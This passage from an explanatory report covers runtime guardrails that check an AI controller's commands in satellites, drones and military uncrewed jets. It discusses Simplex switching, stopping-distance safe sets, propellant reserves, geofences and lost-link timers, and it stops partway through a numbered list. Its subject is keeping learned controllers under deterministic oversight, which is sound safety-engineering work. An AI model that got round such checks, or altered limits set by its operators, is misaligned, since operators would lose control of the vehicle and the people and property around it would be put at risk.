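# Guardrails for AI-enabled autonomous systems: designing, testing and relying on checks between a model and mission-critical actions

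## What a guardrail is and where it sits in an autonomous system

A guardrail is a mechanism outside an AI model that checks the model's output at run time and can stop, change or replace it before it takes effect. In an aircraft, spacecraft, ship, road vehicle or weapon, that output is a command, and the guardrail sits between the command and the machinery that would carry it out. Aerospace engineers call this kind of guardrail runtime assurance. The idea is older than modern AI. A lift, for example, has an interlock that keeps the car still while the door is open. Designers now want to put learned controllers, meaning controllers or planners whose behaviour comes from training, in charge of vehicles, but engineers cannot yet show in advance that a large one will always behave acceptably.

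### One command, from intent to actuator

Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) flew a neural network in orbit to turn a small satellite so that a sensor fixed to its body would look in the direction its operator chose. The sensor must never point within 45 degrees of the Sun. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* describes the layers between the operator and the hardware.

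The operator gives the intent to a mission planner, traditionally a person, who chooses the tasks that will satisfy it. A task execution layer turns each task into a request to the route planner, which returns waypoints. Each waypoint is an orientation for this satellite, rather than a place as it would be for an aircraft. The trajectory planner calculates the orientation the satellite should have at each moment on the way to the waypoint. Low-level control compares that with the measured orientation and converts the difference into speeds for the reaction wheels. These actuators are flywheels that turn the satellite one way by spinning up the other way. Sensor readings travel back up the chain, so each layer can adjust its next command to the result of the last.

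A learned controller can occupy almost any of these positions. In the satellite test, the network produced the waypoints. A team at the University of Würzburg had earlier put a network in the lowest layer, where it commanded the wheels and magnetic actuators directly. *Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research & Development Priorities* (2025), a white paper from AIAA, the American aerospace engineers' professional society, compares the upper, middle and lower layers to a general, a lieutenant and a private, with less discretion at each level down. It also acknowledges that the field has not agreed on how to define the layers or where in them an autonomous decision takes place.

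A check can sit between any two layers of the system, and its position determines what it can catch. If the network proposes a waypoint 40 degrees from the Sun, a check on waypoints can reject it by measuring one angle. But two acceptable waypoints may lie on either side of the Sun, and a check that covers only the end points will pass a turn that sweeps the sensor across it. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues add that guardrails at the waypoint level tend to intervene unnecessarily and cannot directly enforce limits on torque or velocity. A guardrail with access to the low-level commands can make small corrections and enforce several limits at once, but it cannot check from wheel speeds whether the operator wanted this target. The designer can't always choose the position, because different vendors may build different layers and a guardrail can act only on the commands it can reach.

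### Why testing and proof leave a gap

If engineers could establish beforehand that the network never proposes a dangerous waypoint, the check would be redundant. They have two ways to try.

One approach is to test the system. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) works through the numbers for airliners, where catastrophic failures must be so rare that none is expected in the whole life of an aircraft type, or about one in a billion flying hours. If a system has run for some number of hours without failing, and engineers know nothing else about it, the odds that it will run for the same number again are roughly even. Demonstrating the airliner rate by testing alone would therefore take around a billion hours, or 115,000 years. Running a thousand copies at once would still take more than a century.

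Airliners can be certified because engineers have evidence besides testing. They examine the design to build confidence that it contains few or no faults, which makes each hour of testing stronger evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that someone who is already 95 per cent sure a system is free of faults has grounds, after 10,000 hours without failure, to expect 100,000 more, enough to cover a small fleet's first year. Engineers cannot build this prior confidence in a learned controller, because its behaviour comes from numerical weights set by training, sometimes billions of them, and inspecting them does not yield the kind of reason an engineer could check.

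The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) compares the 5 per cent error rate that counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, with the failure rates below one in a billion that critical subsystems achieve. The two figures are more than seven orders of magnitude apart, although the comparison is rough because one misread image need not bring down a vehicle. Not every vehicle has to meet the airliner standard. An operator may accept losing some uncrewed aircraft, and testing can feasibly demonstrate a failure rate of one in a thousand. Even then, the tests must be a fair random sample of the conditions the vehicle will meet, which is hard to arrange.

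The other way is formal verification, which replaces sampled cases with a mathematical proof that covers every case. For a controller in a moving vehicle, the proof has to follow the loop in which the present state determines the network's command, and the command and the physics determine the next state. The verifier starts from a region of possible states, allows for a range of disturbances at every step, and calculates a region that contains every state the vehicle could be in after each step, up to a fixed horizon. The controller passes if none of those regions includes an unsafe state. The result holds only up to that horizon.

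Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, explain why this has not scaled. Some tools encode the network and the physics together as one optimisation problem, which becomes unmanageable as the network grows. Others push approximate bounds forward step by step, and lose so much precision that they may be unable to confirm that a safe controller is safe. Akinwande and colleagues' own method improves considerably on earlier ones, but they still call scalability "the central obstacle" for networks and dynamics of the size that autonomy needs. Proofs about a network alone, without the vehicle, scale much further. Even there, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe verification as an open problem after seven annual contests between the leading tools. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous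 Systems* (2026) lists both scale and the narrow range of properties these tools can express as current challenges. For example, a verifier can prove that small changes to an image leave the label unchanged, but that proof does not show that the label was right, which is what a vehicle depends on.

Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues judge that formal methods for spacecraft are practical only for small state spaces and short time horizons. They describe the result as a "trust gap", in which nobody will allow extensive testing of the systems because they haven't yet been tested enough to be trusted. Guardrails are one way to close this gap. If a separate mechanism will keep the vehicle within its limits, a test team can let the learned controller operate close to those limits, where the data are most useful, and can continue the test after the mechanism intervenes.

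### What "deterministic" means

The AI model that a guardrail checks can be deterministic, like the guardrail itself. A control network of the kind that flew on the satellite is usually fixed once training ends, and it then gives the same action every time it receives the same observation. Such networks are also small, typically with two to six hidden layers of 32 to 512 units each. AIAA likewise says that a network may try actions at random while it learns, but the finished design is likely to be deterministic. The task force worries instead that a slightly different state could produce a drastically different action. A vehicle in the real world hardly ever meets exactly the same state twice, so repeatability on identical inputs gives little assurance about how it will behave.

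Some newer robot controllers are generative models that draw each action from a probability distribution, so the same input can produce different actions. A fixed network's output can also vary slightly between computers, because rounding and the order of arithmetic operations differ. Ladner and colleagues had to specify the software version and hardware platform for their contest, since a case very close to a limit could otherwise change from a violation to a pass.

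Deterministic control here means conventional software or hardware with specified logic and predictable timing that engineers can analyse in full. Somebody wrote down what the Sun check must do, so a second engineer can compare the code with that specification, work out the longest time the check can take, and look for cases the specification missed. A network's behaviour emerges from training data and a score to maximise rather than from a written specification, which is why, according to the National Academies, the established safeguards for critical software do not generally fit it.

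### What counts as a guardrail, and its four parts

Here, a guardrail is a protection that sits outside the AI component and acts on physical commands. Software engineers use the term more broadly. SE-ML's *Apply Layered Guardrails to ML System Behaviour*, an entry in a catalogue of engineering practices, defines guardrails as independent mechanisms that constrain a system at run time, and includes content filters and limits on retries. Bloomfield and Rushby use "guardrails" for protections inside an AI component and call external ones "guards".

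That definition excludes training a model to behave well. Training changes how often a model proposes something dangerous, and leaves nothing between the bad proposal and the actuator when one comes. It also excludes the filters on chatbots, which examine the meaning of text. Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, shows why meaning is not enough. (Or runs a company, STATE16, and so may have an interest in the question, but the arithmetic is easy to check.) A warehouse robot receives the instruction to move to a pallet, and its planner proposes driving at 1.2 metres per second. The distance it needs to stop is

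d = vτ + v²/2a + m

where v is the speed, τ the delay before the brakes act, a the braking deceleration and m a margin. With a delay of 0.25 seconds, braking at 1.6 metres per second squared and a margin of 0.2 metres, the robot needs 0.95 metres. An obstruction to its view means that it can rely on only 0.8 metres of clear floor. A content filter passes the instruction, since there is nothing harmful about fetching a pallet. A guardrail that compares the two distances has to refuse the command or change it. At 1.0 metre per second the same formula gives 0.76 metres, so a modest reduction in speed would do.

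This example contains the four parts of a guardrail. The first is a set of trusted inputs, which are the robot's speed, its braking performance and the length of floor that the sensors can confirm is clear. If the robot used an out-of-date map instead, the comparison would wrongly show that the command was safe, and the robot would drive into any obstacle missing from the map. The second part is the monitor, which determines whether the proposed command is acceptable. The third is the decision logic, which selects the response. The responses in Or's list are to authorise the command, modify it, block it, switch to a fallback, or escalate to a person. The fourth part is the backup, a simpler and trusted source of commands, such as a controlled stop, for when the proposed command is unacceptable. Designs differ mostly in how they combine the decision logic and the backup. The oldest pattern,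 the Simplex architecture, simply switches to the backup.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the same arrangement mathematically, with the guardrail as a function that takes the vehicle's state and the controller's command and returns the command the vehicle will execute. The guardrail must keep the vehicle safe and, subject to that, return a command as close as possible to the controller's. Because the function doesn't refer to how the controller works, proving the guardrail safe gets no harder as the controller grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat the proof each time developers retrain the network.

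The controller can also be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor called over the radio for the student to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the Air Force had begun installing less than two years earlier, detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

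### Two positions on assurance

A system like that one can be so much simpler than whatever it supervises that engineers disagree about how much the quality of the AI matters. Bloomfield and Rushby have named the two extreme positions.

On the trustworthiness position, confidence should come from the AI component itself, and developers earn it through careful training, fine-tuning, protections inside the model and systematic examination of the result. The dependability position gives the component little or no credit for these measures and surrounds it with simpler systems, the last of which engineers build and verify by conventional means. Bloomfield and Rushby say their own view is close to the dependability position, mainly because strong assurance requires an understanding of why a system works, which they think is currently out of reach for learned components. They also cite the precedent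 of industry using bought-in software of uncertain origin in critical systems by containing it in much the same way.

The best argument for using learned components in a guardrail is that some limits are hard to check without them. Others are easy. If an uncrewed aircraft is safe as long as it stays inside a given block of airspace, a conventional navigation system can detect that it is leaving and a conventional guidance system can turn it back. A self-driving car's guardrail, however, must locate pedestrians. In practice it relies on learned perception to do so, and an error there can mislead both the planner and the guardrail. A simple radar that triggers the brakes is an alternative, but emergency braking is a crude response, and collisions ahead are only part of the danger. One American study sorted 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories. Better perception would detect trouble sooner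 and allow a gentler correction, but designers who want it have to place some trust in a learned component and justify that trust.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept this, and regard the two positions as ends of a spectrum. The two sides still disagree about how far to rely on evidence about a well-examined network. The dependability side seems to have the stronger case for the final safeguard, because nobody has shown how to infer a rate of one failure in a billion hours from good test results. The AI still has to be reasonably reliable. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues say that runtime assurance is no substitute for some confidence in the controller, and a guardrail that has to intervene every few minutes will ruin the mission even if it catches every unsafe action.

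Autonomous systems could divide responsibility for safety the way nuclear power stations do. In a power station, an operating system runs the plant, a limitation system corrects it when it drifts out of its normal range, and a shutdown system guarantees safety if both fail. Only the shutdown system has to meet the highest standard, and the other two make shutdowns rare. Bloomfield and Rushby apply the same arrangement to a car. The main AI system identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The conventional emergency system, which cannot tell a box from a boulder, would brake hard at the last moment. A second, more cautious AI system between the two also detects only an unidentified obstruction, but early enough to change lanes.

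## Dividing control and setting limits for propulsion, navigation and communications

Before engineers can build the simple outer layer of such an arrangement, the team has to decide which functions it controls and which numerical limits it enforces. The team first lists the ways the vehicle could be harmed or cause harm. It then decides which functions will stay under deterministic control, defines what the AI may request from them, and rewrites each prohibition as a limit that software can check. A team that started with the limits might write them only for what the sensors already measure and miss a hazard that no sensor covers.

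### From hazards to prohibitions

In their framework for spacecraft autonomy, Hobbs and colleagues list the outcomes to avoid: collision, fuel depletion, structural or thermal failure, and loss of control over the vehicle. The design team works backwards from each outcome to the commands that could produce it. A thruster can empty the tank by firing for too long, cause a collision by firing in the wrong direction, or set the satellite spinning if its thrust doesn't pass through the centre of mass.

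Working backwards also shows that propulsion needs the most caution, because a satellite cannot recover propellant it has burnt. A badly turned satellite may point its solar panels or antenna the wrong way, but it can usually turn back. Early experiments with learned controllers in orbit mostly turned satellites rather than moving them onto new paths. Hobbs and colleagues suggest that this is because turning is safer to test and easier to train, since it has three degrees of freedom and full motion has six.

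Engineers normally write requirements as things a system shall do, such as detecting mines with a stated probability. Fasano and Silva (2026), in *Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, argue that AI also needs negative requirements, stating what the system must not do under any conditions. Their thesis concerns the US Navy's uncrewed undersea vehicles, and their examples include forbidden target types, prohibited manoeuvres near sensitive infrastructure, and regions the vehicle may not enter without authorisation.

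The two kinds of requirement need different tests. A vehicle can miss some mines and still meet its detection target, so testers estimate its average detection rate. But it breaks a negative requirement the first time it does the forbidden thing, so testers look for a single counterexample.

According to Fasano and Silva, safety analyses often imply such prohibitions, but American defence programmes have no structured process for developing and testing them. They propose that a programme derive each prohibition from an operational hazard or a policy, then trace it to the interface where it is enforced and to the test that checks it. A separate software component, which they call a sidecar, enforces the prohibitions. The list stays fixed when developers retrain the AI, and every new version must pass the same tests. Fasano and Silva built this framework from existing literature and did not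 try it on a vehicle, so only argument supports it. A fixed list is still a good idea because it gives a retrained model the same boundaries as the model it replaces.

Software cannot check a prohibition such as "no dangerous manoeuvres near infrastructure" until someone specifies a quantity to measure, a trusted source for the measurement, a threshold, when the threshold applies, and the response to a breach. For a vehicle that inspects seabed cables, an illustrative rule might read, "Within 500 metres of a charted cable, stay at least 20 metres above the seabed and below 2 metres per second. If either limit is breached, stop the propeller and float upwards." This improves on the original wording because people can dispute each figure. A ban on certain types of target is harder to turn into such a rule because checking it may require learned perception, as locating pedestrians does for a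 self-driving car.

### Which functions stay deterministic

The functions that the guardrail will use to recover the vehicle have the greatest need to stay deterministic. If a learned controller could alter the autopilot's settings, the autopilot would be no help when that controller failed. Functions that must respond within a fraction of a second are also poor candidates for AI control, since a mistake may cause damage before another layer can react. There is more time to check decisions such as which search pattern to use or which of several aircraft should investigate a radar contact. These decisions are also hard to write as fixed rules, so AI is more useful for them.

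The US Air Force has built its Collaborative Combat Aircraft procurement programme around a division of this kind. The aircraft are uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters and take direction from the fighters' pilots. In June 2026 the Air Force ordered production aircraft from two companies, General Atomics and Anduril, and bought the AI separately. The US Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* names a pool of six software suppliers, three of which are competing to become the primary provider by summer 2027. The Air Force can license software from any of the six over six years. The aircraft makers therefore have to build jets that stay safe to fly under an AI that the Air Force has not yet chosen and may later replace.

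The programme calls the replaceable part "mission autonomy". It chooses manoeuvres and carries out tasks, and the commander of the Air Force's experimental unit describes it as "essentially the pilot in the seat". Separate software, called "flight autonomy", flies the aircraft. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*, Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the programme, says flight autonomy covers the parts "highly coupled with your flight and safety critical software". The division therefore depends on how closely a function bears on safe flight. It largely matches the division between learned and deterministic software, but the definition does not require all flight autonomy to be deterministic.

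Flight autonomy and mission autonomy connect through a government-owned interface, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA). Every compliant aircraft must have flight autonomy, and all compliant mission autonomy must be able to connect to it. When an operator tells the aircraft to take off, the mission autonomy receives the instruction and commands the flight autonomy, which performs the take-off, so the AI supplier never needs to know how a particular jet moves its control surfaces.

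Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* adds that a consortium including the Air Force developed the standard, along with a kit that AI suppliers use to build their software. The aircraft makers, which know the airframes, are responsible for integrating both kinds of software. The commercial separation is less clear than the technical one, since Anduril builds one of the jets and is also one of the three companies competing to supply the mission autonomy.

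Flights in 2026 showed that the connection works. In February, software from Collins Aerospace flew the General Atomics jet, and General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* (2026) reports that the aircraft followed a ground operator's commands for more than four hours. On 24 February, Anduril's jet flew to a designated point, where Shield AI's Hivemind software took over and completed a series of test tasks. Anduril's Lattice software then repeated them before the jet landed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*.

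The missions have since become more demanding. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) describes how an airborne fighter pilot gave Anduril's jet high-level directives in October. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that by November Hivemind had flown several of the aircraft in formation and through tactics for fighting opponents beyond visual range.

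Estimates of the time the interface saves vary with what people count. According to Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, the standard's public page, autonomy software can move between platforms in hours instead of months. A Shield AI executive told Air & Space Forces Magazine that integrating Hivemind with a new aircraft takes weeks. *Collaborative Combat Aircraft autonomy architecture, air vehicle being developed separately, official says* (Taylor, 2025) reports a laboratory case in which the measured time to replace the operator's interface fell from four months to under five hours. The figures are compatible if a first integration takes weeks and later swaps take hours.

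The Air Force published the standard in late July 2026 (Smith, 2026, *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy*). In its announcement, *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures*, the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center promised rapid updates to mission software "without impacting airworthiness", which is the most important claim for guardrails. It can be true only if the flight autonomy keeps the aircraft flying whatever the mission autonomy requests. Airworthiness is also only part of safety, because an airworthy jet can still enter the wrong airspace or fly too far to get home. A standard interface will carry a bad request as reliably as a good one. Separating flight autonomy from mission autonomy therefore creates a good place for a guardrail, but engineers still have to supply the limits.

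### What the AI may request

A narrow interface, which accepts only a short list of requests with bounded values, protects the vehicle best. A small drone's interface might accept requests to fly to a waypoint, hold position, set a speed between 0 and 30 metres per second, or return home. The list has no request for turning off the geofence, so a faulty AI can't send one. Engineers can also examine every type of request in advance, which they couldn't do if the interface accepted a general command such as "run this script".

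Each request should expire. Suppose the AI sends "fly north at 20 metres per second" and then the AI software crashes. Without an expiry time, the drone keeps flying north and the flight software detects no fault. If requests expire after one second unless renewed, the drone travels about 20 metres before the flight software switches to holding position.

The detail a request needs depends on how much the deterministic software can compute. NAVAIR (2026), the US Navy's air systems command, described a test of its own A-GRA interfaces in which a simulated F/A-18 directed two real target drones to defend patrol locations. An instruction to defend a location suits the exchange between a pilot and mission autonomy, but it is a poor request to send to flight autonomy because deciding how to defend the location requires the AI. A request to flight autonomy should describe a motion that the flight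 software can predict.

The AI also has to receive the vehicle's current limits, which change as fuel burns off or a battery weakens. Otherwise it will keep proposing commands that the guardrail refuses. LSTS's *Core Messages* documents an open standard for messages between vehicle systems, including one called Vehicle Operational Limits. For an aircraft, this message should contain the flight envelope (the range of conditions, such as speed and altitude, in which the aircraft can fly safely) and constraints on how it can move. Each refusal should also include a reason, so that the AI can tell whether the requested speed was too high or the location was wrong.

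The AI can read the limits but must not be able to change them; changes should come from the operator through a separate channel. Every command from the AI to the actuators should be checked against those limits. BAE Systems' *Why military autonomy should think like a brain, not a black box* (2026) proposes a deterministic layer that compares every action with geofences, human authorisation, safety policies and other constraints, whether the action came from a fast reflex or from long-term planning. BAE sells autonomous systems and offers no test results, but its rule would stop designers from exempting the fastest reactions, which they often want to do to save time. The drawback is that the check must run as fast as the quickest layer it supervises.

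### Kinds of limit

Limits can be divided into three kinds. A state limit applies to the vehicle's physical condition, such as its position, speed, temperature or distance from another vehicle. A resource limit applies to something the vehicle uses up, such as propellant or battery charge. An operational limit, such as the boundary of an aircraft's authorised airspace, comes from a rule or a permission and may have no physical basis.

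Limits also differ in firmness. A hard limit must hold at all times, and the guardrail refuses any command that would break it. A soft limit marks a region that the vehicle should avoid but may enter under certain conditions, such as after a warning or with fewer tasks. Negative requirements become hard limits. Placing a soft limit before a hard one gives the AI a chance to correct itself, so the guardrail seldom has to intervene. Here is an example set of limits for a survey drone.

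| Kind | Quantity | Soft limit | Hard limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Height above the ground | Below 60 m, slow down and warn the operator | Never below 30 m except to land |
| Resource | Battery charge beyond what the flight home needs | Below 20%, drop optional tasks | Never below 10% before turning for home |
| Operational | Permitted flying hours | No new tasks in the last 15 minutes | On the ground by closing time |

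For the limit in the last row, the guardrail has to act before closing time, early enough for the drone to fly home and land. If the drone is still in the air at closing time, it has already broken the limit. Limits on position also require the guardrail to act before the drone reaches them.

### Why a limit on position needs a limit on commands

For example, a drone might be flying straight towards the edge of its permitted area at 30 metres per second. It can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and braking starts 0.4 seconds after the decision to brake. The warehouse robot's formula, without the extra margin, gives 30 × 0.4 = 12 metres for the delay and 30² ÷ (2 × 5) = 90 metres for braking, or 102 metres in all.

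A guardrail that checks only whether the drone is inside the area will act too late to keep it there. At 50 metres from the edge, the drone passes the check because it is still inside, but it can no longer stop in time. Even if it starts to brake at that moment, it will cross the line at about 23 metres per second and come to rest 52 metres outside.

A better check combines distance and speed. Let x stand for the vehicle's state, which here consists of the distance d to the edge and the speed v towards it. With τ and a again standing for the delay and the braking deceleration, define

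h(x) = d − vτ − v²/2a

h(x) is the distance that would remain between the drone and the line if it braked now. The drone can stop before the line if h(x) is positive, and exactly at the line if h(x) is zero. If h(x) is negative, it will cross the line whatever it does. The limit is therefore h(x) ≥ 0.

The states that satisfy this condition form the safe set, which in general is the set of states from which the vehicle can stay within its limits indefinitely. The safe set is smaller than the permitted area, and it shrinks as the drone speeds up. At 10 metres per second the drone needs 14 metres to stop, and at 20 it needs 48. Solving the equation for speed gives the maximum safe approach speed at any distance from the edge. At 50 metres, it is about 20 metres per second.

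A command can be unacceptable even if the drone is in the safe set now. Suppose the drone is 104 metres from the edge and flying towards it at 30 metres per second, so that h(x) is 2 metres, and the guardrail runs ten times a second. If the AI requests the same speed and the guardrail allows it, the drone will have moved 3 metres by the next check and h(x) will be minus 1 metre. The guardrail therefore has to refuse the command, even though it only maintains the current speed, and start braking while h(x) is still 2 metres.

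The margin also depends on commands the drone has already accepted. The 102-metre figure assumes a steady speed during the 0.4-second delay. If the last accepted command kept the drone accelerating at 3 metres per second squared through the delay, the drone would reach 31.2 metres per second and need almost 110 metres. The designer can forbid acceleration near the edge or enlarge the margin to cover it, and either choice turns a limit on the drone's position into a limit on what the AI may request.

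The safe set also depends on how the vehicle can avoid the boundary. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, so it has to turn. At 30 metres per second and a bank of 45 degrees, its turning radius is about 92 metres. Adding the 12 metres it travels during the delay, it needs at least 104 metres to avoid a boundary directly ahead, plus the distance it covers while rolling into the turn. The vehicle must also stay safe "for all later time", and a drone that has stopped at the boundary is safe only until its battery runs out. A full definition of x would therefore include the battery charge, and the safe set would contain only states from which the drone can also land.

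Engineers can write most limits as a function that is positive on the safe side and zero at the boundary. For a maximum speed, the function is h(x) = v_max − v. For a maximum temperature, it is the margin below the maximum. The guardrail then checks every limit the same way, by testing whether the command would make its function negative.

### Propulsion, navigation and communications

With the limits in this form, the team can decide for each function who has the final say, what the AI may request, what the guardrail checks, and what happens when the guardrail rejects a request. The table below gives an illustrative allocation. The propulsion row describes a satellite, and the navigation and communications rows describe a small drone.

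| Function | Final authority | What the AI may request | Main limit | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propulsion | Propulsion controller, the only software that can open the valves | A change of velocity and a start time | Propellant left after the burn covers the reserve | Keep the valves closed |
| Navigation | Flight control software, using a conventional estimate of position | A waypoint and a speed | Stopping distance fits inside the geofence | Brake and hover, then land if necessary |
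| Communications | Link manager, under keys that only the operator can change | What to send, when, and how fast | Command receiver always on; time since the operator's last message | Timed sequence ending in a return home |

#### Propulsion

A satellite operator has to keep enough propellant to remove the satellite from orbit when its mission ends. Suppose the satellite has a mass of 200 kilograms when its tank is empty, and that lowering its orbit for disposal requires a change of speed of 80 metres per second. The propellant for this follows from the rocket equation,

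m = M(e^(Δv/u) − 1)

where M is the empty mass, Δv the change of speed and u the speed of the exhaust, here 2,200 metres per second. The answer is 7.4 kilograms. Gauges in weightless tanks are imprecise, so the operator adds 0.6 kilograms and sets the reserve at 8.

The tank now holds 11 kilograms. The AI requests a burn of 35 metres per second to reach a better position for taking images. By the same equation, this would use 3.3 kilograms and leave 7.7, so h(x) = 11 − 3.3 − 8 = −0.3 and the controller rejects the request. It can return the reason and the largest burn that would pass, about 31 metres per second. The AI may well be right about the images, but it has no authority to use propellant reserved for disposing of the satellite. The operator can change the reserve if the images are worth it.

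The propulsion controller must end each burn as well as approve it. A thruster with 20 newtons of thrust uses about 9 grams of propellant a second at this exhaust speed. If only the AI could close the valve and it stopped responding for a minute, the satellite would lose more than half a kilogram of propellant, most of it from the reserve if the burn had been near the limit. The controller therefore calculates the burn's duration beforehand and closes the valve on its own timer.

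Keeping the valves closed works as a fallback for a satellite alone in its orbit, but close to another spacecraft, coasting may lead to a collision. In that case, the fallback has to be an escape burn that engineers have planned in advance, and the propellant reserve has to cover it.

#### Navigation

A geofence is a boundary that software enforces. The simplest version checks only whether each requested waypoint lies inside the boundary, so it can accept a waypoint that the drone would reach too fast to stop before the edge. Suppose the AI requests a waypoint 30 metres inside the edge, to be reached at 25 metres per second. The stopping-distance calculation shows that the drone needs 72.5 metres to stop from that speed, so it cannot arrive that fast and stay within the area.

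The position estimate also has some error. If it could be wrong by 5 metres, the guardrail can assume only 25 metres at the waypoint, and the fastest safe arrival speed is just under 14 metres per second. The guardrail could accept the waypoint and cap the speed, which would still carry out most of the AI's request.

If the drone loses satellite navigation, its position error grows with time. At a metre per second, the 5-metre error reaches 30 metres after 25 seconds. The drone may then be outside the fence even if its position estimate puts it at the waypoint, so the guardrail has to start the fallback before that point. Returning home relies on the position estimate that has just failed, so the drone should land where it is, provided the planners have kept its route over places where it can land.

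Shield AI advertises that Hivemind can reroute around no-fly zones, Mobility Engineering Technology reports. This is useful because fewer of the planner's commands will be refused. The aircraft still needs a geofence outside the AI, because if the planner fails, its ability to avoid the zone would fail too.

#### Communications

The main communications hazard is that the operator loses the ability to command the vehicle. The AI can have wide freedom over what the vehicle transmits, such as which images to send first and at what data rate. It should not be able to switch off the receiver for the operator's commands or change the keys used to verify them. If a mission requires radio silence, the vehicle can stop transmitting and still receive commands.

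When the link fails, a timer starts, and the flight software works through actions that the operator chose before launch. For a survey drone they might be:

- Up to 10 seconds: carry on, because short dropouts are common.
- At 10 seconds: accept no new tasks from the AI and try the backup radio.
- At 1 minute: fly to a holding point inside the geofence.
- At 5 minutes: return home along a route that avoids closed airspace.

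The guardrail should start the return when the timer ends or at the last moment when the charge will cover the flight home and the landing reserve, whichever comes first. If the holding point is 18 kilometres from home and the drone flies at 25 metres per second, the return takes 12 minutes. With another 5 minutes in reserve for landing, the drone must leave with at least 17 minutes of charge. A drone already at the holding point when the link fails can wait the timer's full 5 minutes if it has 22 minutes of charge, but only 2 minutes if it has 19.

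Only a genuine message from the operator should reset the timer. A report from the AI that the link has recovered isn't enough, and neither is a radio signal, which could be interference or a recording of an old command. The design also has to allow for an opponent who deliberately blocks communications. If every drone turns for home after 5 minutes without contact, anyone with a jammer can end the mission and predict where the drones will go next. A military operator might prefer that they finish a reconnaissance task first, and should decide this before launch.

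These times would not work under water. Fasano and Silva point out that acoustic links are slow and intermittent and that satellite links are unavailable at depth, so an undersea vehicle spends most of its mission out of contact. Its timer should start when it misses a scheduled contact, and may run for hours. The operator can't correct anything during that time, so the vehicle's onboard limits have to cover situations that an aircraft could refer to a person.

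### How limits go wrong

A guardrail can enforce every limit perfectly and still fail if the limits are wrong. Limits that are too tight cause false interventions, in which the guardrail intervenes even though the proposed command was safe. Suppose the same drone crosses a corridor 300 metres wide at 30 metres per second, with a geofence on each side. If it needs 102 metres to stop, it may fly in either direction at that speed within the middle 96 metres. A cautious engineer who assumed braking of 3 metres per second squared would calculate a stopping distance of 162 metres. The margins at the two edges would then overlap, leaving no such band. The drone would have to slow down on every crossing, and its operators would have good reason to switch the guardrail off.

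Limits that are too loose are often based on numbers that used to be correct. If a heavier payload reduces the drone's braking from 5 to 4 metres per second squared, it needs 124.5 metres to stop, and a guardrail that still uses 102 metres will let it stop 22.5 metres outside the fence. Deterministic software can have such errors as easily as the AI. A safety review traced the April 2026 crash of a General Atomics prototype to an autopilot's miscalculation of weight and centre of gravity, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash*. Engineers therefore have to recalculate the limits when the vehicle changes, in addition to following Fasano and Silva's rule of testing each new version of the AI against the same limits.

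A missing limit is harder to notice, because nothing on the vehicle will report it. Suppose the designers of the satellite had capped each burn at 1 kilogram of propellant and set no limit on the total. Four burns of 0.9 kilograms would each pass, but together they would use 3.6 kilograms when only 3 were available above the reserve. Reviewers can look for such gaps by going back to the list of hazards and trying to cause each one without breaking any limit. A reviewer who tried to empty the tank this way would quickly find the series of small burns. The same exercise exposes limits set on the wrong quantity, such as a rule that a drone must stay 120 metres above sea level, which would allow it to fly into a 150-metre hill.

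Contradictory limits leave the guardrail with no acceptable command. For example, two of the drones could be flying in line towards the edge of the area at 30 metres per second, 20 metres apart. The leader reaches the point where it has to brake. The drone behind brakes equally hard but starts one second later, so it would travel 30 metres further than the leader while stopping and would hit it. The geofence therefore requires the leader to brake, while the separation rule forbids it. Each drone was inside the safe set for the fence, and both would also have met a separation rule based only on the current gap.

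The same problem can arise whenever limits are combined. A vehicle can have a safe response to each of two hazards but no single response that is safe for both, so the states that satisfy every limit separately may not form a safe set when the limits apply together. Engineers can find these conflicts in advance by looking for permitted states in which every available command breaks some limit. It is usually best to keep the vehicle out of such states. A minimum gap of 30 metres, plus a margin, would let both drones stop.

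Some limits will still conflict. A satellite may be on a collision course with only its disposal reserve left in the tank. A requirement never to spend that reserve "under any conditions" would forbid the burn needed to avoid the collision, which would leave debris that no disposal burn could remove. Before launch, the operator should rank collision avoidance above preserving the reserve and write the exception into the reserve rule. The exception should allow the propulsion controller to release the propellant for an avoidance burn when the warning comes from a source other than the AI.

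## Switching to a trusted backup controller

A guardrail that blocks a command to a moving vehicle has to supply another one. If it only blocked a drone's command to keep flying towards a geofence, the drone could still coast across it. The Simplex architecture switches control to a second, simpler controller whenever the first one's proposed command is unacceptable.

### How the switch works

Take the earlier drone, flying at 30 metres per second towards a geofence 104 metres away and needing 102 metres to stop. Its learned controller plays the part that papers on Simplex give to the "advanced controller", which performs well but which nobody has fully verified. Its backup controller can only brake and hover. Ten times a second, the guardrail runs through the same steps:

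1. The learned controller proposes a command, in this case to hold the current speed.
2. The monitor calculates where that command would leave the drone at the next check.
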